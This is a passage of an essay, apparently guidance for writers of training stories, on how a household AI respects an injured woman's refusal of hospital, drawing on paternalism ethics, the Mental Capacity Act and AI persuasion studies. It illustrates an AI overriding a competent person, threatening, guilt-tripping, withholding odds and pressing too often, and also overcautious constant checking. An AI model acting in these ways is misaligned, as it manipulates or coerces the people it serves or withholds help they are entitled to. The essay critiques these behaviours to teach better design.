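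Her opening example is a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it's a sports drink. She would grab his arm, even if she had told him what it was and he didn't believe her. Nearly everyone would agree, but soft paternalism already permits this, since the man is mistaken about a fact and doesn't want to drink antifreeze. The example doesn't show that it's acceptable to stop someone who understands the danger and accepts it.

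Conly also defends paternalistic laws, not interference by individuals. She thinks such laws need an elected government behind them, and that human irrationality gives no group a claim to rule over others, because everyone shares it. Neither safeguard applies to an AI in someone's home. Nobody elected it, and if it is wiser than nearly everyone, as Dearnaley wanted such characters to be, it doesn't share the irrationality that is supposed to keep people equal. So a writer can't use Conly's argument for laws to justify a household AI that overrides people.

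Gerald Dworkin, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that deciding for oneself is part of a good life and can't simply be traded against health. He lists people who knowingly put something else ahead of their health, such as cancer patients who refuse chemotherapy to preserve their fertility, and a judge who ignored warnings that continuing to work would shorten his life. The woman might belong on this list, since she may understand the risk of a bleed and still prefer it to another night on a hospital ward.

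These objections make soft paternalism hard to defend as an absolute limit. It still looks like a good rule for a protective AI character, because the character can usually talk to the person first and may be wrong about what is good for them.

### How "not voluntary enough" can stretch

A more practical worry is that soft paternalism could permit almost everything that hard paternalism does. Feinberg required a choice to be more voluntary the more serious and irreversible the possible harm. Factual mistakes, faulty reasoning, strong emotion and lack of careful thought can all make a choice less voluntary.

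Nearly every choice has one of these defects. The woman has just fallen, she is shaken, and she says no at once. Because death is irreversible, the AI could demand an extremely high standard before accepting her no. It could keep "making sure" until she gave in, without ever admitting that it was overriding her.

Feinberg's critics on both sides have noticed the problem. Conly complains that Feinberg counts as involuntary many acts we would normally call voluntary. She also doubts that there is a neutral way to decide whether being informed requires only having heard the facts or vividly appreciating them. Pope, a legal scholar who wants to keep soft and hard paternalism separate, argues that Feinberg stretched the soft kind to justify restrictions that are really hard. In *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* (2004), Pope adds that confusing the two leads people to apply the wrong standard,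 because soft paternalism is morally uncontroversial and hard paternalism is not.

Arneson also argues that someone who races a car on a foggy road without thinking may be acting entirely in character, and may even be proud of living that way. It is odd to call this the choice of "no one at all", as Feinberg did with nonvoluntary choices. Similarly, a woman who has made quick, stubborn decisions all her life is still acting in character when she makes one about a hospital.

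The best protection against stretching is to require evidence of a defect in the person's judgment other than the choice itself. Her refusal of the ambulance is not, by itself, a reason for the AI to doubt her judgment. She must also be able to pass whatever check the AI uses, and once she passes, the AI has to stop checking. The law on mental capacity in England and Wales takes a similar approach.

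### The conditions of a valid answer

A yes or no is valid if the person has the relevant information, has capacity, and is free from undue pressure.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* counts the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, or of not deciding, as information relevant to a decision. In the fall case, the AI should explain to the woman why taking a blood thinner and being alone add to the danger. It should also tell her what going to hospital would probably involve, since she can't compare the options if she hears only about the dangers of one. Mill thought a warning label on poison doesn't restrict the buyer's liberty, because nobody can wish not to know that something is poisonous, and much the same applies to telling the woman about her blood thinner.

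If she still disagrees after hearing this, the AI should consider whether she has the facts wrong or has different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a person who jumps from a window believing he will float to the ground with one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. The AI should correct the woman if she says that blood thinners stop people from bleeding, but there is no factual error to correct if she says, "I know it might be a bleed, and I'd still rather be at home."

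A person's answer must be free from undue pressure, so it doesn't count if the AI got it by threatening them, manipulating them or wearing them down. For this reason, Underhill's signature on the humanoids' form in "With Folded Hands" would have been worthless.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it is made. The first section of the Act sets out five principles:

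- Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise.
- They may not treat the person as unable to decide until they have taken all practicable steps to help, without success.
- An unwise decision isn't enough to show that someone lacks capacity.
- Anything they do for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests.
- Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

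The duty to help first is useful to a writer because it gives the AI something to do. Perhaps the woman gives muddled answers because her hearing aid fell out when she hit the floor. The AI can turn off the radio, ask her to put the hearing aid back in and repeat its questions, rather than conclude that she is confused.

Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is unable to make a decision if they can't understand the relevant information, can't retain it long enough to decide, can't use or weigh it, or can't communicate their decision in any way. In its notes to the Act, the government calls this a "functional" test because it looks at how the person decides.

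The order of the test's questions also matters. According to SCIE's *Mental Capacity Act*, a guide from an organisation that advises on social care, the Supreme Court supported a particular order in 2021. The assessor first asks whether the person can make the decision, with support if necessary. The assessor continues only if they can't, asking whether their mind or brain is impaired and then whether the impairment is the reason. An AI that started with the impairment would reason that the woman's refusal is probably confused because she has hit her head and head injuries cause confusion. In the order the court supported, her injury is a good reason to check whether she can decide, but it doesn't show that she can't.

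### Testing capacity without making every refusal a symptom

The head injury makes the fall case difficult because it could impair the judgment she needs to respond to the AI's warning about it. Under the Act, an impairment may be temporary and what counts is whether she can decide at the time, so she could pass the test at nine o'clock and fail it by midnight.

A scene can test this in a few lines of ordinary conversation. The AI explains the risk and asks her to say in her own words what she thinks could go wrong. She answers, "You think my head's bleeding and I won't know until it's too late. I spent eleven hours in that corridor in March. I'm staying in my chair." She has understood the risk, kept it in mind, weighed it against something she cares about, and told the AI her decision. She may be making a bad choice, but the AI now has good evidence that it's her own.

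In another version she also refuses, but says she has to be home before her mother gets back, although she is at home and her mother died decades ago. When the AI explains again, she agrees that she has fallen, and a minute later asks why her head hurts. She can't retain or weigh what it tells her, probably because of the injury. She refuses in both versions, so a reader or a model can learn the difference only from how she reaches her decision.

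The AI should sometimes check a yes as well. If a dazed woman says "whatever you think, dear" but can't say what she has agreed to, she hasn't given valid consent, although calling an ambulance may still be right because she can't decide. If the stories tested capacity only after people said no, a model could easily learn that disagreeing with the AI is a sign of confusion. It could also start checking all the time, as Gemini did with its requests for clarification. Many refusals in the stories should therefore pass the check, and small ones, such as turning down a cold compress, don't need one.

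The hardest scene is one where the evidence is mixed. The woman can repeat the risks, but she is slower and more irritable than usual. On Feinberg's account, the danger of death raises the standard her choice has to meet. Under the Act, the same four abilities matter whatever the stakes, and any court presumes she has capacity and decides the question on the balance of probabilities. One way to combine the two approaches is for the AI to check more carefully when the stakes are higher, without requiring better reasons from her than it would for any other decision. It might ask her twice, some minutes apart, and offer to put her through to a nurse.

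A nurse would also be better placed to judge. The mental health charity Mind's guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, explains that friends and family can assess someone's capacity for simple everyday decisions, but that a health professional may have to assess it for harder ones, such as consent to medical treatment. Parliament didn't have AI assessors in mind when it passed the Act. A story can show the AI being open about its limits, for example by telling her, "You sound like yourself to me, but I'm not a doctor."

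### Permission in advance

Some of the difficulty would disappear if the woman had told the AI beforehand what to do. Suppose that when she set it up, she said, "If I fall and don't answer you, call an ambulance." This settles the matter if she is unconscious, but not if she is sitting up and telling the AI not to call, because her instruction was for when she doesn't answer.

Even permission that did cover the situation wouldn't bind her while she can still decide. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets people refuse particular treatments in advance, for a time when they lack capacity. They can withdraw that refusal whenever they have capacity, without putting it in writing. It would be strange to make an advance yes to an ambulance harder to take back than that refusal. An AI that answers her with "but you agreed to this in March" treats her earlier permission as a contract she has broken.

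In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose something similar for AI advice. Users would choose in advance whether the model should do as they ask, think with them or challenge them. If they chose to be challenged, the model would have to give a reason for pushing back, and they could still overrule it.

A stronger kind of advance permission is the Ulysses contract, named after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. *Steering clear of Akrasia* (Brenna, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the medical version, in which patients make a decision in advance and give up their ability to object to it later if they lose capacity. The usual example is bipolar disorder. During a manic episode, someone may spend ruinous amounts of money long before they meet the legal conditions for compulsory treatment. While well, they can specify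 that they want to be admitted to a psychiatric ward against their will if a partner or friend sees them behaving in ways they have defined (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). They can also list treatments they would refuse.

In an internet survey that researchers ran with the charity Bipolar UK, 82% of people who had lived with bipolar disorder endorsed self-binding directives, according to King's College London's *Advance directives for mental illness raise deep ethical questions*. Most explained that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Standing and Lawlor write in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that capacity comes in degrees, so a person who just passes the usual test while objecting may still be less competent than when they signed. A systematic review, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, also lists reasons against these contracts, including reduced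 autonomy, difficulty assessing capacity, and possible harm. It recommends safeguards such as help with drafting and independent review.

Philosophers disagree about how much of their future freedom people may give away. Mill thought nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so gives up the liberty that is the reason for respecting their choices. Feinberg thought people may bind their future selves much further. But a narrow contract gives up very little. The woman could tell the AI, "If I've hit my head and I get the date wrong twice, ring my daughter, even if I tell you not to." She chooses the trigger and the response, and can change both when she is well. "Do whatever you think best, and never mind what I say" has no such limits and is much closer to Mill's slave contract.

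The argument from experience is also weaker for her than for people with bipolar disorder, who have often been through several episodes and know how their judgment changes. She may never have had a head injury before.

### Silence, and the son who bought the device

If the woman says nothing, she may be neither agreeing nor refusing, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it. When the AI asks whether it may phone the neighbour and she turns up the television, she has not agreed. If she doesn't respond to her name, she may be unable to answer, and the AI still doesn't know what she wants. A story should make clear whether she is ignoring the AI or can't respond, perhaps by having the AI ask again, louder, and then ask her to tap the chair if she can hear.

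The AI may have permission from her son, who bought it, set it up and ticked a box saying that it should call an ambulance after any fall. He probably meant well, and he may be paying for it, but this gives him no authority over her medical decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act, he could have such authority if she had granted him a lasting power of attorney for her welfare while she had capacity. Even then, he could use it only when she lacked capacity or he reasonably believed that she did. As long as she can decide for herself, her refusal overrides his permission.

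This makes a good scene because the AI has to disappoint someone who also loves her. It might tell her, "Your son asked me to call an ambulance whenever you fall. I'd like to, but it's up to you." It would be better still if the AI had told the son that the decision would be hers when he ticked the box.

### When a no may not count

If the woman is unconscious, the AI has no current answer to respect. The Act protects a carer who has taken reasonable steps to check whether the person has capacity, and who reasonably believes that the person lacks it and that acting is in their best interests. An AI character in the same position should call the ambulance at once.

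The case is harder if she refused at nine o'clock and stops responding at eleven. The notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* cite a High Court ruling, in a case about a blood transfusion, that a competent adult's advance refusal stays binding after the person becomes incompetent. But the woman said no to hospital while she was sitting up and feeling well, and she didn't say what she would want if she collapsed. The AI can avoid guessing by asking her at nine, "If you stop answering me tonight, may I call them then?" Most people would probably say yes, and this question shows concern for her more clearly than asking about the hospital again.

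If she is confused but awake, her no still matters, but it doesn't settle the matter. Anyone deciding in her best interests has to consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and whether she is likely to regain capacity soon. They may use force or confine her only if it is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to that harm. So if she is terrified of strangers, the AI might ask the ambulance crew to wait in the hall while a neighbour she knows sits with her.

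With young children the presumption is reversed. Mill excluded them from his rule that people should be warned of a danger but not forcibly stopped, and the main powers of the Mental Capacity Act don't apply to anyone under 16. If a four-year-old wants to go out to the road, the AI should keep the door locked and call a parent, whatever the child says. It can still explain why and offer the back garden. A fifteen-year-old understands far more, so a story shouldn't treat the two alike.

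A suicidal crisis is the most disputed case. Soft and hard paternalists disagree about what to do if someone has made a settled, informed decision to die, but they agree that a short-term intervention should come first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that anyone who knows that people are subject to depression would agree to such interventions, to find out whether depression is the cause and try to treat it. If the woman says that she won't go to hospital because she would be glad not to wake up, the conversation is now about suicide. The AI should stay with her, ask her directly about suicide and quickly get a person to help her, which it can do without settling the philosophical dispute.

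The opposite mistake is to treat every dangerous refusal as a wish to die. None of the cancer patients on Dworkin's list wanted to die, but they had something else they wanted to keep.

### How often to ask

Asking for consent to everything seems to work badly. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 450 people in the United States for personal information, including things they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An AI agent then wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with those colleagues or relatives. The agent asked some people to approve every message, sent messages for others without asking, and asked the rest only when a separate model detected something that might be sensitive.

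People whose agent asked for approval based on risk felt more in control than people whose agent always asked, by 0.48 on the study's scale (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). They also worried less about privacy and trusted the agent more. The difference in felt control is surprising because people who approved every message had more actual control. Zhang and colleagues suggest that constant requests tire people and shift the work of spotting problems onto them.

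Asking for approval according to risk may also have helped people notice when the agent revealed something private. Of the people asked this way, 68% judged this correctly, compared with 62% of those asked to approve every message and 58% of those asked to approve none. With about 150 people per group, these differences could be due to chance. But more than a third of the people who could have stopped every message misjudged whether it revealed something private, which suggests that clicking "approve" is often a poor sign of informed consent.

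The study was about embarrassment in a chat, where less is at stake than with a head injury. Its approach also works only if the agent recognises the risk. The detector missed 61 of the 2,250 messages and raised only three false alarms, and people who had experienced a miss trusted the agent less. A household AI should ask about an injury more readily than this agent asked about secrets, because overlooking a bleed is far worse than asking one unnecessary question.

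Asking permission for every small thing may also harm the character. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic worries that a model taught always to recommend professional help, even when this doesn't help the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about them. An AI that asks this often could give the same impression, since each question makes the woman responsible for whatever happens next.

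In the fall case, the AI should ask before calling the ambulance, phoning the neighbour or waking her during the night, because each would intrude on her. It can turn on the hall light without asking, as long as she can tell it to turn the light off. If she agrees to the night checks, it shouldn't ask permission again before each one. It can simply wake her at two, as they arranged, and ask what day it is.

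### A test for a scene of consent

A writer can check a scene by asking whether the person could have said no and what would have changed if they had. Drafting a few lines of that version helps, even if the story never uses them.

In one possible version, the AI asks, "Shall I call an ambulance?" She says yes, and the ambulance arrives within a minute because the AI had already called it. It would have come even if she had said no, so the AI was only informing her of its decision, though the dialogue looks considerate. Underhill's form fails in the same way.

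A story can also fail more subtly, by making it too hard for the woman to refuse. If refusing the ambulance means losing the night-time checks and the call to her neighbour, the AI is using its help to pressure her. In a sound version, the AI accepts her refusal to go to hospital and still offers the rest of its help.

A scene should fail the test if the AI is right to act without an answer, because the person is unconscious or a child is running towards the road. The writer shouldn't have the AI ask someone who can't answer and treat their silence as a yes. The AI can act, and when an unconscious person wakes up, it can tell them what it did.

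## Warning without coercion

As long as the woman in the fall case can decide for herself, the AI has to accept her refusal, but it can still tell her she is making a mistake. Mill thought a person's own good never justifies compelling them, but is a good reason for "remonstrating" with them, or for reasoning with, persuading or entreating them. But words can compel people too. "I will have to tell your daughter" could be an honest warning or a threat, and a writer needs to know which before giving the line to a protective character.

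### From informing to forcing

Joel Feinberg put the ways of getting someone to act on a scale, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes. It runs from simple requests through persuasion, manipulation and coercion to outright compulsion. A similar scale for the fall case might look like this:

| What the AI does | What it might say |
| --- | --- |
| Informs | "You take a blood thinner, so a knock on the head is more dangerous for you than for most people." |
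| Argues | "You want to be well for the wedding in June. A scan tonight would make that a bit safer." |
| Nudges | "I've put the ambulance number on your phone. You only have to press it." |
| Manipulates | "After all your son has done for you, you'd put him through this?" |
| Threatens | "If you stay here, I'll stop answering when you call." |
| Forces | "They're on their way, and I've unlocked the door." |

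The order is only approximate. A cruel enough guilt trip could be worse than a trivial threat, such as refusing to play the radio.

Nudging is the hardest step to judge. A nudge is a subtle, non-coercive influence meant to help people choose better. Some nudges just make information easier to use, but others exploit quirks in how people think. For example, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that a doctor has to state the figure one way or the other. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other but still aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

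The AI can largely avoid the problem by giving her both figures. It still has to say one first, but she doesn't have to work out the other herself.

### When a warning is a threat

Most recent work on coercion starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of Nozick's definition. Applied to the fall case, the AI coerces the woman into going to hospital if and only if all of these are true:

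1. The AI aims to keep her from staying at home.
2. It tells her something.
3. What it tells her indicates that, if she stays, the AI will bring about a consequence that makes staying less attractive to her than going.
4. She finds this credible.
5. She doesn't stay.
6. Part of her reason is to make that consequence less likely.

Under the fifth condition, a threat she defies isn't coercion. That distinction matters less in a training story than in a court, because a model could learn to make threats even from a character whose threats fail.

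Offers can have the same structure as threats. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" also attaches an unwelcome consequence to one of the customer's options. To tell them apart, Nozick compares the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A robber's victim would normally keep both her purse and her health, so the robber is threatening to make her worse off. The travel agent's customer wouldn't normally get a free holiday, so he loses nothing by saying no.

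Whether "I will have to tell your daughter" is a threat therefore depends on what would normally happen. If the woman asked the AI last year to let her daughter know about any fall, the AI will report this one whether or not the woman goes to hospital, and it is only reminding her. If the AI normally keeps her affairs private, and would keep quiet if she went to hospital, it is using the call as a penalty for staying at home.

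In the difficult version, the AI has been reporting the woman's falls to her daughter for months without permission, and tonight it offers to say nothing if she goes to hospital. This is better than what she has come to expect, so it looks like an offer, but it is a threat when compared with how the AI ought to treat her. Nozick considered a much worse case with the same structure, in which an owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip one beating if the slave does as he says. When what usually happens differs from what ought to happen, Nozick uses whichever baseline the person receiving the proposal would prefer. The woman would presumably prefer the one where her falls are her own business, so the AI is threatening her.

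Alan Wertheimer, whose book *Coercion* is the standard work on the subject, relies on the moral baseline and adds a second test. A proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than they ought to be, often by violating their rights. It coerces them only if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. If the daughter would only be cross on the phone, the AI has made a fairly weak threat, which the woman can reasonably ignore. If the daughter has said that one more fall means a care home, the same words could well be coercive, so the writer can't judge the line without knowing the family.

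A simpler check works for most scenes. A warning describes something that will happen whatever the AI wants, such as a bleed getting worse, while a threat describes something the AI will do because she gave the wrong answer. The words "have to" obscure the difference by making the AI's choice sound unavoidable.

The check has exceptions. "If you stop answering me tonight, I'll call an ambulance" describes what the AI will do, but it isn't coercive, because the AI isn't using the ambulance to deter her from passing out or proposing to make her worse off than she ought to be. If she objects, they can discuss it.

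The threat would still be wrong if the AI never intended to make the call. Scott Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* argues that a credible bluff is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. An AI that invents a symptom deceives the woman about her health, while one that bluffs about her daughter both deceives her and makes itself one of the things she has to fear.

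### When a warning manipulates

Philosophers agree much less about manipulation. Most accounts treat it as bypassing someone's reason, as trickery, or as pressure, and each account covers some bad lines of dialogue but not others.

An influential version of the first account, by Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, defines manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition would cover an AI that secretly turns down the heating so that the woman feels ill and changes her mind. It doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, because she would know what the AI was doing.

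On the trickery account, a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a belief is faulty if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant. "After all your son has done for you" counts as manipulation on this account, because it tries to make the woman feel guilty when she has no reason to, about a decision that is hers to make. But the account has difficulty explaining why nagging would be manipulative, since nagging may not give her any false belief or misplaced feeling.

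The pressure account deals with nagging best. Faden, Beauchamp and King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. The AI would put the same pressure on the woman if it said, "I'd be so disappointed in you." It could also do this without saying so, through the flat voice and the hall light that goes off early.

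Some philosophers accept that manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, and others doubt that anyone can define it. A writer doesn't have to settle this. Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, it is more useful to identify the feature of the influence that looks wrong and ask whether it is wrong. An editor can check a story this way, line by line.

All of these accounts allow the AI to sound emotional. If it is worried about her, "I'm worried about you" is true and suits the situation. The line becomes manipulative if the AI exaggerates the worry, or keeps returning to it so that she will agree just to make the AI feel better.

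### What a good warning contains

A good warning tells the listener what the danger is, how likely it is, what can be done about it and how sure the speaker is. It also makes clear that the choice belongs to the listener.

Writers leave likelihood vague more often than any other part of a warning. "A serious risk" could mean one chance in two or one in a thousand. "Three times the usual risk" is just as vague unless the listener knows the usual risk. With "three people in a hundred," she can picture the risk and remember the other ninety-seven.

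Hospital studies of people who hit their heads while taking blood thinners generally find bleeding inside the skull in a few of every hundred who seem well. The rate is higher among people who are vomiting, drowsy or confused. It also depends on the drug, and the studies leave out people who never went to hospital. The warnings below use a round 3 in 100 for illustration. Writers should check any number against current medical guidance before putting it in a training story, because the model may learn it.

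The AI should also say how sure it is. It may know a lot about head injuries but very little about hers, since it can't examine her or scan her head. Saying so makes the warning more accurate and gives her a good reason to talk to a nurse.

### The same warning, twice

Here are two versions of the warning, which use mostly the same facts:

| | As a fair warning | As pressure |
| --- | --- | --- |
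| The danger | "You've hit your head and you take a blood thinner. You could have a bleed inside your skull and still feel fine." | "You could be bleeding to death right now and you wouldn't even know." |
| How likely it is | "Out of a hundred people like you, about three would have one and ninety-seven wouldn't." | "You're in far more danger than other people." |
| What can be done | "A scan would show it, and it's easier to treat early. You might have a long wait." | "They can save you, but only if you go this minute." |
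| How sure the AI is | "I can't examine you, so I might be wrong either way." | "I've read thousands of cases like yours. You've had a shock and you're not thinking straight." |
| Whose choice it is | "I think you should go. It's up to you." | "I can't make you go. But I will have to tell your daughter, and you'll regret this for the rest of your life." |

Both opening lines describe the same danger, and neither is strictly false. But the second version keeps her attention on dying, which is the least likely outcome, and gives her nothing to compare it with.

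The line about likelihood is true, but it misleads her because the AI leaves out that most people in her position have no bleed, perhaps fearing she would take this as a reason to stay at home. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation". The speaker sincerely believes a justified conclusion, knows a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against it, and withholds that fact so that it won't mislead them. A protective character is especially prone to this, because it means well and is often right. But the woman is the one who has to weigh a 3% chance of a bleed against another night in a corridor, and she can't do that if the AI hides how small the chance is.

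"Only if you go this minute" turns a good reason for hurrying into a deadline the AI can't know. It also leaves out the wait, which is her main objection.

In the fourth line, the AI asserts its authority and tells her to distrust her judgment. Its only evidence that she is confused is that she disagrees.

In the last line, the AI first respects her choice and then attaches two penalties to it: the threat about her daughter, and a prediction it has no basis for, since she will probably be fine. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), which had AI agents talk with members of the public about AI policy, explicitly ruled out this kind of appeal. It told the agents not to state aggressively that people would deeply regret their choices.

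A fact-checker would find little to correct in the second version apart from the deadline and the prediction. So checking a story's medical accuracy isn't enough to catch a warning that relies on pressure.

### How often to repeat it

Suppose the AI gives the fair version and she says no. A worried character will want to try again every ten minutes.

Hospital monitors sound so many unnecessary alarms that nurses and doctors become slower to respond or turn the alarms down, and may then miss a real one. This is known as alarm fatigue. In the same way, if the AI repeats its warning every ten minutes while nothing changes, the woman will probably stop listening and may not notice when it has something new to tell her.

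Repetition can also make her more stubborn. Motivational interviewing, a counselling method that therapists first used with problem drinkers, is based partly on the observation that people who feel pushed tend to defend what they are already doing. The counsellor asks people about their own reasons for and against changing, and asks permission before giving information. In the fall case, the AI might ask, "What puts you off going?" If she says she spent eleven hours in a corridor last time, it can offer to find out how long the wait is tonight, since describing the bleeding a third time wouldn't address her objection.

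One good warning may achieve most of what a long conversation would. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had AI models argue with Americans who believed conspiracy theories about those theories. In an experiment with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's beliefs worked about as well as a whole dialogue. Conspiracy theories are very different from head injuries, and people in a survey aren't frightened or in pain. But the result counts against the idea that the AI has to keep talking to have any effect.

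Continuing to argue isn't always manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who keeps offering rational arguments after the other person has made clear that they don't want to hear them. This seems excessive but not manipulative, because the person is only offering arguments. The woman would still be right to find it intolerable in her own living room.

A reasonable rule is that the AI should warn her again only when something has changed, such as when she has misheard, forgotten what it told her, asked a question or developed a new symptom. If she vomits at ten o'clock, the AI should say at once, "That's new, and it makes a bleed more likely. I think you should go now. Will you?" If nothing has changed by half past ten, it shouldn't mention the hospital, although it can still talk to her about other things.

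### An AI that persuades too well

This approach assumes that talking leaves people free to disagree. A critic could say that an extremely persuasive AI would pressure the woman just by making its case, even if it did so fairly.

The evidence that AIs can be this persuasive is strong. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, AIs and humans tried to change people's minds about British policy questions. The humans included elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had picked the issues, prepared for hours and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AIs shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

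In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AIs' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they provided. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters. The restriction cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People were also bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

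This gives a writer a good reason to keep the warning short. An AI that recites thirty-seven facts about head injuries to a shaken woman pressures her even if every fact is true, because she can't check or answer them all. She can much more easily refuse a warning that lasts a few sentences and then pauses for her reply. Brevity doesn't remove the AI's influence, though, since the restricted AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion.

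The AI should still have some influence. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes manipulation, which deceives people, from persuasion, which gives them reasons they can inspect and reject. The conspiracy experiments suggest that AIs can persuade legitimately. Costello and colleagues removed one possible cause of the effect at a time. The AI remained about as effective when people knew in advance that it would try to change their minds, when its instructions were to inform rather than persuade, and when its replies were half as long. It became much less effective only when it had to argue without facts or reasoning. If the woman goes to hospital because she has learned something true and relevant, the AI hasn't wronged her.

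The same result also means that "I'm only giving you the facts" is no defence. Facts are what persuade people, so the AI has to choose them carefully.

Another reply to the critic is that AI persuasion may be weaker outside experiments. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that experiments probably overstate the threat to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into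 openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also argues that the strong effects in studies haven't carried over to the real world.

This is reassuring about elections but much less so about the fall case. A household AI can start a persuasive conversation at any time, and a woman who has just fallen may not be able to leave the room. It also matters little to her that the effects fade, because the AI only has to change her mind for as long as it takes an ambulance to arrive. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AIs' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

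Since she can't easily walk away, she needs another way to end the conversation. If she says, "That's enough about the hospital," the AI should drop the subject until there is something new to report. A story can show this, and the AI should stop the first time she asks.

### A warning that is too quiet

A writer trying to avoid coercion might have the AI say only, "You may wish to consider seeking medical advice." This doesn't pressure the woman, but it also doesn't tell her that her blood thinner matters, how likely a bleed is or what the AI thinks, so if she refused, her refusal wouldn't be informed.

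The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess. The opposite vice is holding back advice that might help, or making no attempt to stop a guest from driving home drunk. A drunk driver also endangers other people, so that example would justify more than the AI may do for a woman who is risking only herself. The point about advice still applies fully to her.

*The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2025) argues that chatbots that always err on the safe side can also hurt people with health anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder, by encouraging worst-case thinking and unnecessary visits to the doctor. The researchers tested three chatbots on only 21 questions, based on the concerns of two members of their team, so this is more an argument than a measurement. Their complaint is about exaggerating small risks, which an AI can do even in a gentle tone.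 They want the response to fit the actual risk, and a 3% chance of a bleed that could kill her deserves a plain warning.

The AI can be blunt without being coercive. It can tell her, "I think this is a mistake. Please go." This is entreaty, which Mill allowed. It hides nothing from her, and she can refuse without penalty. It also sounds much more caring than a recommendation to consider seeking advice. The warning has succeeded if she has heard the risk, the odds and the AI's honest opinion, even if she still wants to stay in her chair.

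## Proportionality: how much protection a danger justifies

In the fall case, after the AI has given the woman a fair warning and she has clearly refused to go to hospital, it could still check on her during the night, put her through to a nurse, tell her daughter or send for an ambulance anyway. Judges face a similar problem when a government restricts someone's rights to prevent harm, and courts in many countries use a four-part test that a writer can borrow.

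### The four-part test

The best-known version comes from a Canadian drugs case. Police caught David Oakes with eight small vials of hashish oil, and the law at the time presumed that anyone possessing a narcotic intended to sell it. Oakes argued that this violated the presumption of innocence. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the judges agreed and set out when a government may limit a right. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* still treats their test as the established one. It has four steps:

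1. Legitimate aim: the goal must be important enough to justify limiting a right.
2. Suitability: the measure must actually help to achieve the goal.
3. Necessity: it should restrict the right as little as possible.
4. Fair balance: the good it does must justify the harm it does. In a summary by Simon Fraser University, the more severe the harmful effects, the more important the goal has to be.

The narcotics law failed the suitability step. Fighting the drug trade was an important aim, but having a small amount of a drug doesn't show that someone means to sell it. German courts had used similar steps for decades, and the idea goes back to 19th-century limits on the Prussian police.

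The order of the steps is useful because a measure that fails an early step is rejected, however serious the danger. A few months after Oakes, in a case about Sunday shop closing, the Canadian court relaxed the third step to require only that a measure restrict the right as little as is reasonably possible. An AI needs the same latitude, since it can't leave someone on the floor while it searches for the perfect response.

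The "least restrictive" rule in the Mental Capacity Act is a version of the necessity step. It requires decision-makers to consider whether a less restrictive measure would achieve the purpose "as effectively", so a gentle option that hardly works doesn't rule out a harsher one that does. The rule applies only to people who can't decide for themselves, so a carer can't use it to justify overriding a competent refusal, even by the gentlest means.

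### The fall case in numbers

Assigning numbers to the AI's options shows where each one fails. All the numbers below are assumptions, including the risk of a bleed, which stays at 3 in 100.

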